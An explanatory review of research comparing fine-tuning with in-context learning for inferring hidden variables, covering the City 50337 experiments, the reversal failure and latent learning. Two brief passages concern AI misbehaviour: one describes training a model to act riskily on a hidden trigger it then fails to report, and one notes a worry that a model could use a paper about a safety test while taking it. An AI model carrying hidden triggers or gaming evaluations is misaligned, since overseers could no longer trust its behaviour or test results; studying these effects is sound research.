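# Learning a hidden variable from fine-tuning data or from examples in the prompt

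## Two ways for a model to learn from the same examples

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long first round of training on a very large body of text. People can then teach it from a set of examples in two common ways. With fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on the examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. With in-context learning, a user puts the examples in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, and the weights don't change.

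*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, compares fine-tuning with putting examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples for each task. A GPT-3 prompt usually had room for 10 to 100, because the model could read only 2,048 tokens at once. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognizes one from pretraining, and they intended their terms to cover both possibilities.

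A hard test for either method is a fact that the examples imply together and that none of them states.

### City 50337

Suppose a model reads that a place called City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. The place must then be somewhere on a ring around Sydney. Its distance from Santiago, 11,800 km, gives a second ring, which crosses the first in at most two spots. A third distance is usually enough to identify the city as Paris, even though none of the statements contains the word "Paris". The city's identity is a latent variable, a hidden value that generates the examples and that the examples jointly imply.

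Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of this kind. They chose five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), gave each a random five-digit number, and generated about 5,000 training documents per city, each with a distance or a compass direction. They compared these cities only with known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not infer the answer from a close neighbor. They also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km, so that it would not match a figure memorized in pretraining. But in the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of every document, they told the model that a GPS company encodes real cities by number. This was a large hint, because the model then only had to work out which city each number stood for.

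A latent variable can also be a quantity. In another of their tasks it is the bias of a coin, and each training document reports a single flip, which carries almost no information about the bias. They calculate that it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% accuracy whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time.

### The setup in symbols

A function T generates the training documents from the latent variable z, D = {d₁, …, dₙ} ~ T(z), and a function E generates the test questions from the same z, Q ~ E(z). The questions differ in form from the documents: the documents give distances, while the questions ask for a country, a name or a local dish. A model that has only memorized 5,000 distances can't readily answer a question about food, so a good score on Q is evidence that the model has inferred z and combined it with information from pretraining.

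Now write θ for the original weights, θ′ for the weights after training on D, and q for one question from Q.

| | In-context learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | θ | θ′ |
| Prompt | d₁, …, dₖ, then q | q alone |
| Where the evidence about z is | in the prompt | in the weights, if anywhere |

The comparison is between answering a question q with the examples in the prompt, P(answer | d₁, …, dₖ, q; θ), and answering it after fine-tuning on examples, with only the question in the prompt, P(answer | q; θ′). When the fine-tuned model answers well, it has inferred a latent variable from many training examples and used it without any of them in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning.

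A shot is a training document placed in the prompt as an example, so the prompted model above gets k shots. For the city task, Treutlein and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 200 shots, choosing documents that measured the city in question against the most populous known cities. The fine-tuned model had thousands of documents, so this was not a data-matched comparison, in which both ways of learning receive the same examples in the same number.

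A developer who wants to know what a model would learn from a body of text can put some of that text into a prompt and ask questions, which takes far less compute than a training run. This test works only to the extent that what a model learns in context predicts what it would learn from fine-tuning. A wrong prediction could have serious consequences in the case Treutlein and colleagues had in mind, where a developer deletes a dangerous fact from the training data but leaves hints of it scattered over many documents.

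### Chain of thought and baselines

A score on Q depends on what the model is allowed to write before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the name "chain of thought" to a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token, so a model that must answer immediately has a single pass to get from 200 distances to the first token of a city's name. A model that can write first can list candidates, check them against the distances and reread its notes. Treutlein and colleagues ruled out chain of thought for both the fine-tuned and the prompted model, though the prompted model has the more obvious use for it because the distances are in its prompt.

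A score also has to be compared with a baseline, which is the score a model would get without having learned the latent variable. A model that has learned nothing may well guess Paris because the city is famous. The original model makes a poor baseline because it mostly declines to answer when asked what City 50337 is, so its score is unfairly low. For open questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the model being tested answered "Paris" regardless of which unnamed city they asked about. A model that answers "Paris" every time does no better than this baseline.

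For multiple-choice questions, the researchers did use the original model as a baseline, but they had to correct for its tendency to pick the most geographically central country from a list of neighbors. When the answer was France, they listed the countries around Belgium, including France, so that the correct answer was not at the center. Measured against baselines like these, fine-tuning on the examples succeeded on the city task, while putting them in the prompt did not.

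### Doing the task, stating the variable, using it

"The model learned it" can mean several things. A model may perform the training task, which is the narrow prediction that the examples demonstrate, such as the distance from City 50337 to a city missing from the training data. It may state the latent variable z when a reflection question like "What city is City 50337?" asks for it directly. Or it may use z in a new task without being asked for the city's name, for instance by picking out a dish that people eat there.

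A model that predicts distances from Paris accurately has not necessarily identified Paris. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that a model can succeed at its training task without learning the rule behind it. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets in orbit. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law determines from the masses and the distance, and its predictions were poor. When they searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces, they got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The network could continue an orbit without using the law of gravity.

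That network had 109 million parameters and had never seen ordinary text, but large language models sometimes do poorly too. In a task called Mixture of Functions, Treutlein and colleagues picked two functions out of five, say x − 1 and 3x, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs without naming either function. The model matched the training distribution almost perfectly. It did poorly when asked to pick the two functions from a list of all five, though still better than its baseline.

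A model can also use a variable that it reports poorly. After fine-tuning on coin flips, GPT-4 bet more on heads when the coin favored heads, but it was much weaker at reporting whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8. The reason is unclear because training exaggerated the biases. Models trained on a coin with a true bias of 0.8 predicted heads more than 90% of the time. A wrong report could therefore mean that the model cannot report what it has learned, or that it has learned the wrong number. The researchers rescored the answers against the exaggerated biases, but the result was inconclusive.

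Reflection answers are erratic in other ways too. GPT-3.5 gave the right definition for x − 1 about 65% of the time, but for x + 5 it tended to answer x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned model named Istanbul because Istanbul is better known, even after the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. They therefore chose famous cities for the main experiment, which makes City 50337 a fairly easy case.

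The same gaps appear when models work from a prompt. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, asked models to predict the values of an unknown function from a few points or from none. Even with no points, the predictions could follow a regular trend, such as a straight line, which the models could not always describe. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a study of rule-learning in text games, reports a rank correlation of 0.54 between how well a model states a game's rule and how efficiently it plays, compared with 0.85 for human players. Some models may play well by retrieving examples they have seen rather than using a rule.

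So the choice of questions can determine the result of a comparison. If Q contains only reflection questions, it will miss a variable that the model uses but cannot name. Scores on the training task alone can also mislead, because a model can do well on the task without finding the variable.

### Induction and deduction

Finding City 50337 takes inductive inference, which here means inferring one hidden value from many observations. Each distance narrows the answer a little, so losing any one of them would do little harm. Deductive inference derives a consequence from stated facts, and a single missing fact can make that impossible.

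In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested something close to deduction. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, with no examples of how the chatbots talk. One description might be that a company called Latent AI makes the Pangolin chatbot, and another that Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The correct reply is in German, though the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German. The models failed when each description appeared in only one wording. When trained on 300 paraphrases of each description, they could act on a single description and succeeded in some cases that required combining two.

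The same distinction applies to prompts. *Inductive or Deductive?* (2024) compares a deductive setting, where the prompt includes the rule, such as the number base for an arithmetic problem, with an inductive setting, where it contains only a few worked examples.

The two ways of learning can overlap. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, studied a mixture of the two called abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation of some observations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, then showed it sample replies from one of them in the prompt and asked for that chatbot's name. GPT-4o could identify Pangolin from replies in German, but it struggled with the other two chatbots. The city task also mixes the two to a small degree, because a model can infer Paris from the observed distances only if it already learned the map of the world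 in pretraining.

The distinction matters because studies that compare prompts with fine-tuning do not all test the same kind of inference. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares the two methods largely on inferring the consequences of stated facts, including the reversal failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot produce A when given B. A method that does better on these tests could still do worse at inferring a hidden city or a coin's bias.

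### Where the term "out-of-context reasoning" came from

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on definitions that linked a random string to a famous person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. They also fine-tuned it on separate documents with questions and answers about "xyz". The model could learn whom the string stood for only from data outside the prompt. They called this "out-of-context learning", in contrast to in-context learning.

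Berglund and colleagues borrowed the adjective for their term "out-of-context reasoning", which means the ability to recall facts from training and use them at test time, even though the prompt does not directly relate to them. They worried that a model could draw on a paper about a safety test while taking that test. Treutlein and colleagues then added "inductive" to the term for cases where the model infers latent variables.

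Owain Evans, a co-author of both papers, later gave a broader definition of out-of-context reasoning in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026). By his definition, it occurs when a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text available to the model. The reasoning may take place in the forward pass or during training. In one of his examples, which needs no fine-tuning, a model immediately names the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature for the year Taylor Swift was born (Camilo José Cela, 1989). Another example is arithmetic without written steps, where all the numbers are in the prompt.

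Read literally, this definition also covers a model that has 200 distances in its prompt and answers "Paris" without writing out any reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues would count that as in-context learning, because the observations are in the prompt. Evans acknowledges that other definitions exist. Comparing prompting with fine-tuning requires the narrower definition, because the two methods differ in where the examples are.

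## The view that training can teach what a prompt does not reveal

Fine-tuning may be able to teach a model a hidden variable that the same model can't find when the examples are in its prompt. The best evidence is the experiment that City 50337 comes from. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same kinds of documents, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, and asked it the same questions. Fine-tuning did better on average in all five tasks, and in three of them the prompted model learned essentially nothing.

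The experiment dates from 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. It is still a standard example, and Evans used it in 2026 to illustrate how a model can infer the structure behind many separate facts. The experiment supports the view if it shows that some hidden variables, not necessarily most, are easier to learn from training than from a prompt.

### The five tasks

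Locations is the City 50337 task, with questions about the country, name and food of each of the five numbered cities.

In Coins, the model learns to predict single flips of four coins with neutral names such as KLS. Two coins are fair, one favors heads, and one favors tails. Each biased coin has a 70% chance of landing on its favored side in half of the training runs and an 80% chance in the other half. The questions cover which way a coin is biased, by how much, and how to bet on it.

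In Functions, the hidden variables are 19 simple functions of whole numbers, such as x + 14 or x/3 rounded down, each with a random six-letter name. Each training document is a few lines of Python that apply a function to a number, followed by the output. To answer the questions, the model must define the function, pick its description from a list, or find an input that produces a given output.

The Mixture of Functions task does not name the hidden variable. For each document, a program picks one of two functions at random and shows three inputs with their outputs. The model later has to identify the two functions. The researchers added this task because a name like "City 50337" might help a model by giving it something to associate the answer with and by hinting at what there is to find.

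In Parity Learning, eight variables with nonsense names each equal 0 or 1. Each training document states whether the sum of four to six of them, sometimes with repeats, is odd or even. The test questions are about the values of single variables. This is a well-known hard problem because one sum rarely determines any single value. For example, if X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, either exactly one of the three equals 1 or all of them do.

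### What each model received

Treutlein and colleagues used the same prompt condition in every task as they did for the cities. GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning or chain of thought, answered questions with 10, 100 or 200 relevant training documents in its prompt. In Locations and Parity Learning, each document consisted of two chat messages, a question and its answer, so the longest prompts had 401 messages including the final question.

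The documents in each prompt depended on the question. In Functions, a prompt contained only documents about the functions that the question involved. In Parity Learning and Mixture of Functions, any document can help, so prompts contained a random selection. In Locations, prompts covered only the city in question, except when the question was which of the five numbered cities is in France. Those prompts also included documents about other cities, because documents about only one city would have revealed the answer.

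The fine-tuned models had trained on far more documents than a prompt could hold.

| Task | Training documents | GPT-3.5 runs | GPT-4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 25,225 (5,045 per city) | 10 | 5 |
| Coins | 6,000 (1,500 per coin), used four times | 24 | 8 |
| Functions | 96,000 (about 5,000 relevant to any one question) | 10 | none |
| Mixture of Functions | 6,000 (three inputs and outputs in each) | 20 | 10 |
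| Parity Learning | 32,000 | 10 | 5 |

The documents were less varied than these totals suggest. In Locations, 5,000 documents for each numbered city paired it with one of 500 known cities, using two kinds of question (distance and direction) and five wordings of each. The other 45 compared the numbered cities with one another or with themselves. To avoid filling the data with cities from a few large countries, the researchers picked a country at random and then took its most populous unused city.

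Repeating the training guards against flukes. In Locations, Functions and Parity Learning, every run used new random names, so the result couldn't depend on a lucky association with one string of letters or digits. In Coins, the researchers varied which coin had which bias.

The models almost never trained on the kinds of question they would later face, except in the Functions task. About half of the documents in that task asked for more than a single output, for example by having the model apply one function to the result of another. These documents covered only eight of the 19 functions, and the researchers tested the model's ability to combine functions on the other 11. They included this practice because combining functions was too hard for the models without it.

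The two conditions also used different versions of GPT-3.5 on both function tasks. The researchers fine-tuned a June 2023 version but prompted a January 2024 version, because the older one couldn't fit 200 examples in its prompt. The difference between versions is probably small, but it makes the comparison on those tasks a little less controlled.

### Scoring and baselines

A model's score is the probability it assigns to the correct answer, averaged over questions and runs. When the answer was a single letter, the researchers could read this probability from OpenAI's interface. For longer answers, they sampled the model repeatedly and counted how often it was right. In Functions, they ran the code the model wrote and checked its outputs over a range of inputs, so a definition counted as correct even if it was written differently from theirs.

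For most questions, *Connecting the Dots* uses a shuffled baseline like the one for Paris, which measures how often the model gives one variable's correct answer when asked about a different variable. When the question asks for a function's definition, a model that always gives one of the 19 definitions, without having learned which belongs to which name, averages 1/19, or about 5%. The baseline can be lower if some of the model's answers aren't definitions, which makes it easier to beat. The measured baseline for this question was 3%.

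To compare the two methods, the researchers averaged the scores on all the test questions in a task into one number, which they called a crude measure. It is crude because a guess is right about 20% of the time with five options, 50% of the time with two, and almost never when the model must write a definition from scratch. An average of 40% could therefore be good in one task and no better than guessing in another. Comparison with the baseline within each task is a better guide to whether the prompted model learned anything.

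### Cities and coins

On the task it was trained for in Locations, GPT-3.5 predicted distances to new far-off cities with an average error of 283 km and always got the compass directions right. When asked to name the numbered city without being given options, it was right 56% of the time. It also did well on multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were hard to rule out, such as the capitals of nearby countries, or Marseille and Lyon when the answer was Paris.

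The food questions required an extra step, because the model had to get from the city to its country and then to a dish. When the other four options were dishes from neighboring countries, the fine-tuned model gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%. The researchers had already confirmed that GPT-3.5 could match the dishes to their countries, so a mistake more likely came from not knowing the city than from not knowing the food.

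With the documents in its prompt, GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline on the questions about countries, cities and food, even at the best of the three prompt lengths. A rerun with GPT-4o on the distance task and the open questions gave better results, but they were still worse than those from fine-tuning.

In Coins, the prompted model also essentially failed, but the fine-tuned models had mixed results. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 beat its baseline on questions that depend only on which way a coin is biased, such as whether to bet 25 or 75 on heads, but it couldn't tell a biased coin from a fair one. Fine-tuned GPT-4 did very well on both.

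Neither model was good at reporting how large the bias was. When the researchers asked whether a biased coin came up heads 70 or 80 times in 100 flips, every fine-tuned model leaned towards 80, but those trained on the 80% coin leaned further. The size of this preference alone was enough to identify the training coin for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. So the weights held information about the size of the bias even when the model's answer was wrong, and a test that only counted right and wrong answers would have missed most of it.

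### Parity and its two kinds of score

The gap between fine-tuning and prompting was widest on Parity Learning. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 gave the correct value of a variable an average probability of 80%, whether the question was in English or in Python. It could also use the value in other code, for instance by dividing it by 3 or working out which of two words a program would print. GPT-4 did better. When GPT-3.5 was given 200 sums in its prompt instead, it couldn't even do the training task, which was to work out whether a new sum was odd or even.

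The fine-tuned models got some help from their prompts. After training on thousands of documents whose only answers were 0 and 1, they had trouble answering in any other form. For four types of question, the researchers therefore began the prompt with a few worked examples about other variables, whose values it stated. These examples showed the model what kind of answer to give but contained no information about the eight hidden values.

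Even with this help, fine-tuned models often gave answers of the wrong kind, such as a number when the question asked for "True" or "False". Prompted models usually gave the right kind of answer but hadn't learned the values, so they often scored about 50%, the same as guessing. If invalid answers count as wrong, a fine-tuned model can score below a prompted model even when only the fine-tuned model has learned anything about the values.

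Treutlein and colleagues corrected for this in their overall comparison by normalizing the scores, that is, rescaling the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to 100%. For example, a model might give the right answer 45% of the time, the wrong valid answer 15% of the time, and an invalid answer 40% of the time. Its raw score would be 45%, which looks like guessing. Its normalized score would be 45/60, or 75%, because three quarters of its valid answers are right. After this correction, guessing scores 50% under both methods.

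The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that Parity scores from different parts of the paper are not all on the same scale. The researchers report in one place that the prompted GPT-3.5 scored close to 60% overall, and in another that it did worse than its baseline on almost every type of question. Each question has two valid answers, so when the correct answers are evenly split, a shuffled baseline can't exceed 50%, and a score of 60% would beat it. Both reports can therefore be true only if they refer to different measurements.

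The 60% measures overall performance, while the result below baseline compares the prompted model with itself on shuffled questions, one question type at a time. Normalizing can raise a score by removing invalid answers, and so can reporting the best of the three prompt lengths, as the researchers did here. They don't say how much of the difference between the two results either choice explains. This matters little for the conclusion, because 60% is a poor result when guessing gets 50%, and the prompted model also failed at the training task.

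### The tasks where prompting worked

The prompted model did learn something in the two function tasks. In Functions it beat its baseline on every type of question, though it stayed behind fine-tuning overall. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had these scores on four of the questions, according to *Connecting the Dots*:

| Question | Fine-tuned score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the function's definition | 43% | 3% |
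| Pick its description from a list | 74% | 20% |
| Find an input for a given output | 60% | 11% |
| Apply one function to the result of another | 23% | 8% |

The prompted model did better than the fine-tuned models only on the last of these, function composition. The researchers don't explain why. Unlike the other questions, composition involves two hidden variables at once, and the fine-tuned models were weak at it even after practice with other functions. It's a little unclear how weak, because the scores in the table put them 15 percentage points above their baseline, while the paper's text gives a margin of 6%. Either way, a model that has learned two functions from training may still have trouble combining them in a single answer.

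Finding an input for a given output is impressive because the models only saw inputs followed by their outputs, and language models often fail to reverse what they have learned. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". The researchers suggest that functions avoid this problem because they are simple rules, whereas "A is B" can be an arbitrary link between two names. A model that has identified a function as x − 1 can use what it learned in pretraining about undoing subtraction, so it doesn't need to have seen the reversed example.

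The functions might also have been easy because they appeared so often in GPT-3.5's pretraining data. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned it on additions and subtractions with constants of up to about 1,000. It could still write definitions for functions such as x + 883, which is unlikely to have appeared often in pretraining. This is good evidence that fine-tuned models can learn less familiar functions, but it doesn't help compare fine-tuning with prompting, because the researchers skipped the prompt condition here to save money.

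In Mixture of Functions, both methods gave weak results. The fine-tuned model did poorly when asked to pick the two functions from five. This question gave no credit for getting only one of them, so a random pair would be right one time in ten. But the model could say that there were two functions and give the largest or smallest output possible for a given input.

The prompted model beat its baseline on most of these questions, but it got worse as the researchers added documents. Fine-tuning did better overall, though both methods did poorly. This result is much less striking than the one in Locations, where the fine-tuned model identified the city more often than not and the prompted model showed no measurable learning.

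### How reliable the fine-tuned models were

Excluding refusals, GPT-3.5 named the correct city only 56% of the time, even though the cities were famous and there were more than 5,000 documents for each.

The model's distance predictions were also uneven. The training data left out cities less than 2,000 km from the hidden one, and the predictions were much worse for those cities. A person who had worked out that City 50337 was Paris would find Brussels easier to place than Lima. The researchers think the model had trouble producing distances shorter than any in its training data. If so, it could identify Paris in one question and fail to use that knowledge in another.

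In the Functions task, the outcome could differ even between functions that are about equally simple. The fine-tuned model could usually define x − 1 but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It seems to have learned that x + 5 adds a small number without being able to state which one. The researchers' possible explanations include the way the model splits text into tokens and the influence of the other functions it was learning, but they didn't settle on one. Some of the difference could be noise.

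Even a random function name could interfere with the model's answers. When the name started with "py", the model sometimes answered with the kind of text that Python prints when a programmer displays a function without running it, apparently because it treated the question as a request for that text.

On the training task, the models greatly exaggerated the coins' biases. They gave a coin that favored one side 70% of the time about an 82% chance of landing on that side, and an 80% coin about a 97% chance. This may partly explain why every model preferred "80" to "70". If a model had learned 82% from a 70% coin, "80" was the more accurate report of what it had learned.

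The researchers considered two possible causes for the exaggeration. OpenAI had trained these models on human feedback, which can make outputs less varied than the training data. OpenAI's fine-tuning service might also have included an undisclosed step that usually helps but did harm here. Rescoring the answers against the exaggerated biases was inconclusive. The multiple-choice results stayed the same, while on the open question GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse.

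GPT-4 was more reliable than GPT-3.5 in all four tasks where the researchers fine-tuned both. In Locations, this could be because GPT-4 learned the training task better, since its typical distance error was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. In the other three, GPT-4 was no better at the training task but still did better on questions about the hidden variable, which suggests that stronger models learn more from the same training. But OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned the two models differently, so the researchers were cautious about attributing the difference to size. In Parity Learning, they also tested two sizes of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. Both beat the baseline, and the smaller one was better at stating the variables' values.

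A later test on a newer model gives more reason for doubt. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated Locations and Functions with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training small added components called adapters. When they put adapters on every layer, the model showed almost no ability to answer questions about the hidden variable in either task.

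An adapter on one layer did much better. With the function 3x + 2, accuracy was high for adapters on a range of early and middle layers. In Locations, some middle layers gave results clearly above zero. Wang and colleagues think the smaller adapter worked because it was less prone to overfitting, which means fitting the training examples too closely to generalize beyond them.

They also found a case where neither version worked. They trained Gemma to take risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. Gemma followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but it did worse than the original model when tested on whether it could report having such a trigger.

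These experiments show that a model can have all the evidence in its training data and still fail to learn the variable because of a choice about how to train it. They had no prompt condition, so they can't show that prompting would have done better. OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so it's hard to say how much GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded because the training method happened to suit the tasks. The Llama 3 result reduces this uncertainty a little, since the researchers ran that training themselves, also with LoRA. But they used 384,000 documents, 12 times as many as for the GPT models.

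### What the researchers claim

Treutlein and colleagues wanted to know whether models could infer hidden variables from training at all. They chose tasks and questions to demonstrate that ability and made no particular effort to optimize the prompts. In a footnote to their introduction, they make clear that they are not claiming fine-tuning beats prompting in general.

The researchers did put that kind of effort into fine-tuning. They wrote most of the documents as Python code because that had worked better in early trials. They chose the training settings through early trials with GPT-3.5, and for the open-ended question about a coin's bias, they tried many wordings and kept one that seemed to work slightly better. In Mixture of Functions, they put a sample training prompt with its answers blanked out before each question because it helped. These choices are reasonable in a study of whether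 something is possible, but they would favor fine-tuning in a comparison of the two methods, as the ban on chain of thought probably did.

This weakens the result in Mixture of Functions the most, because better prompts might have closed the gap there. The results in Locations and Parity Learning are harder to explain away, since the prompted GPT-3.5 had up to 200 relevant documents and learned nothing that the researchers could reliably detect. At least when they answered immediately, models of that generation could learn some hidden variables from fine-tuning but not from a prompt. The researchers took the failure of prompting as a sign that the tasks were hard, and that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the variables during training.

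The result also depends on what the model has to learn. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* gave Gemini 1.5 Flash matched data through fine-tuning and in its prompt, and tested it mostly on the consequences of stated facts. The model generalized more flexibly from the prompt.

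## The view that context is the more flexible learner

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports a result for Gemini 1.5 Flash that supports the view that context is the more flexible learner. On this view, fine-tuning teaches a model facts in roughly the form the training text states them, whereas a model with the text in its prompt can also reverse the facts and combine them.

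Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues had already found, in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, that transformers have different inductive biases for information in the prompt and information in their weights. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some answers over others when the examples allow several. But few studies had given fine-tuning and in-context learning the same data, so the DeepMind team compared the two on matched data.

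The researchers used mostly invented facts, so that Gemini 1.5 Flash couldn't know the answers from pretraining. They fine-tuned it for 200 to 1,000 steps on 8 or 16 documents at a time. To test learning from the prompt, they put the whole training set before each question. When the dataset was very large, they used a random eighth of the documents instead, because the documents repeated many facts and the model did worse with very long prompts. The prompted model therefore never had more data than the fine-tuned one, and sometimes had less. They scored both versions by comparing the probabilities each gave to several possible answers, so neither could write out its reasoning first.

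### The reversal failure

The difference was largest on a dataset of fictional celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, a 2024 paper by Lukas Berglund and others. Its 3,600 training examples link names to short descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington to the director of "A Journey Through Time". The name always comes first for one group of celebrities, while a second group has examples in both orders. The test gives the model a description from the first group and asks for the name, with three wrong names as alternatives.

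With all the examples in its prompt, Gemini answered almost every question correctly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. In the training data, only names from the second group came after descriptions, and the fine-tuned model tended to choose those names whatever the description was. Summify's *Distinct Modes of Generalization from Parameters and Context*, an automated summary of a Stanford lecture on this research, gives accuracies of 99% for the prompt and 26% for fine-tuning. The 26% doesn't match the paper, but it is still about as good as guessing.

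The failure follows from how language models train. Write A for the name and B for the description.

1. Because a model predicts text from left to right, the sentence "A is B" trains it to make P(B | A) high, which is the probability of the description given the name.
2. The name comes first, before anything that could identify the person. The sentence gives the model no practice at predicting the name from the description.
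3. The test question starts with the description, so the model needs a high P(A | B), which the training did not directly raise.

If the model's probabilities were consistent, it could compute P(A | B) from P(B | A) by Bayes' rule, P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B). But training only adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, which doesn't force the model's answers to different prompts to be consistent.

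When the sentence "A is B" is in the prompt, a model can find the description B and take the name A from the same sentence, so it doesn't need to have stored P(A | B). Pretraining probably teaches this skill, since ordinary text often states a relation in one direction and then uses it in the other.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that do produce reversals, such as hiding words anywhere in a sentence and training the model to fill them in. Across four tests, these methods worked only when the training made the model predict the name itself. The researchers also found little evidence that a successful model had stored one fact it could use in both directions. Its internal activity looked more like two separate entries, one for each direction. Function inversion by fine-tuned models is not an exception, because it relies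 on undoing a known rule.

### Facts about femps and gruds

The team also tested reversals with made-up words. They wrote a hundred comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and put each into ten short articles with different opening phrases. The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The prompted model again did better, but by a smaller margin.

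The made-up words may explain the smaller margin. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model got much worse at that test too. The researchers suspect that a model has trouble using a long prompt full of words it doesn't already know.

Another dataset has 69 syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two statements. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply "All troff are yomp". The model had to pick the right conclusion from six, which combined "all", "some" or "no" with the conclusion's two nouns in either order. The fine-tuned model did better than guessing here, but the prompted model did much better overall. The fine-tuned model might have got some answers right by association. If "troff", "glon" and "yomp" often appear together in its training data, it may give "All troff are yomp" a high probability without using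 any logic. Association gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism.

The largest of these datasets is closer to a real body of knowledge. The team took 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and "warm-blooded" became "rony". They then wrote 2,200 documents of 4 to 20 sentences, mostly in the style of short encyclopedia articles. The wrong answers in the test were true of other things in the dataset, so the model couldn't rule them out just for sounding odd.

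| Test | Example | Advantage of the prompt over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A trained fact in other words, in the same direction | Some |
| Reversal | From "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds" | Larger |
| Syllogism | From "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" to "gruds are rony" | Larger |
| Category holdout | All the properties of a category, when the training data only gives its parent category | Minimal |

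### Where the advantage shrinks

The category holdouts are syllogisms with most of the other clues removed. Suppose the only training fact about gruds is that they are abmes. To infer that gruds are rony, the model has to combine this fact with what it has learned about abmes. This was hard with both methods, so the prompt's advantage on ordinary syllogisms may depend partly on the extra clues.

Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals on this dataset, though prompting still did much better. The team attributes these reversals to related facts in the training data. A model that trains on "birds include eagles" may also train on "eagles have wings", which helps it guess that eagles are birds. This is a weaker ability than reversing a sentence, because the model infers the answer from other facts. The celebrity dataset has no such related facts, which may be why fine-tuning failed completely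 there.

The prompted model did somewhat better even on questions about rephrased facts, which need no inference, so part of fine-tuning's deficit may come from not having learned the facts well enough. The reported settings allow at most about seven passes over the 2,200 documents. More training might narrow the gap on syllogisms, but it's unlikely to fix the reversal failure, since repeating "A is B" gives the model no practice at predicting A.

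The advantage also depends on the model. With a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. The main comparison covers only one model family from 2024, so we can't tell from it how large the difference is in current models.

Fine-tuning does sometimes extend a stated fact. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt describe models that train on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then correctly answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. The question and the training sentence both start with the name, so the model can recall Tokyo from the name, as it did in training, and combine it with what it learned about Tokyo in pretraining. The food questions about City 50337 require the same step.

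### Latent learning

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation, taken from experiments on rats in the 1920s and later. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats went straight to the food or water. They had learned something that was useless to them at the time, which psychologists call latent learning.

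Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability when they learn through their weights. They describe a training example as a text x, a task t and the correct answer f(x, t). For instance, x might be "Plato taught Aristotle" and t the question "Who did Plato teach?" Another task, t′, might be "Who taught Aristotle?" The model may be able to do both kinds of task, and could answer t′ if x were in its prompt. But they claim that training on x with t generally doesn't store the answer to t′, so the model will fail when it gets t′ without x.

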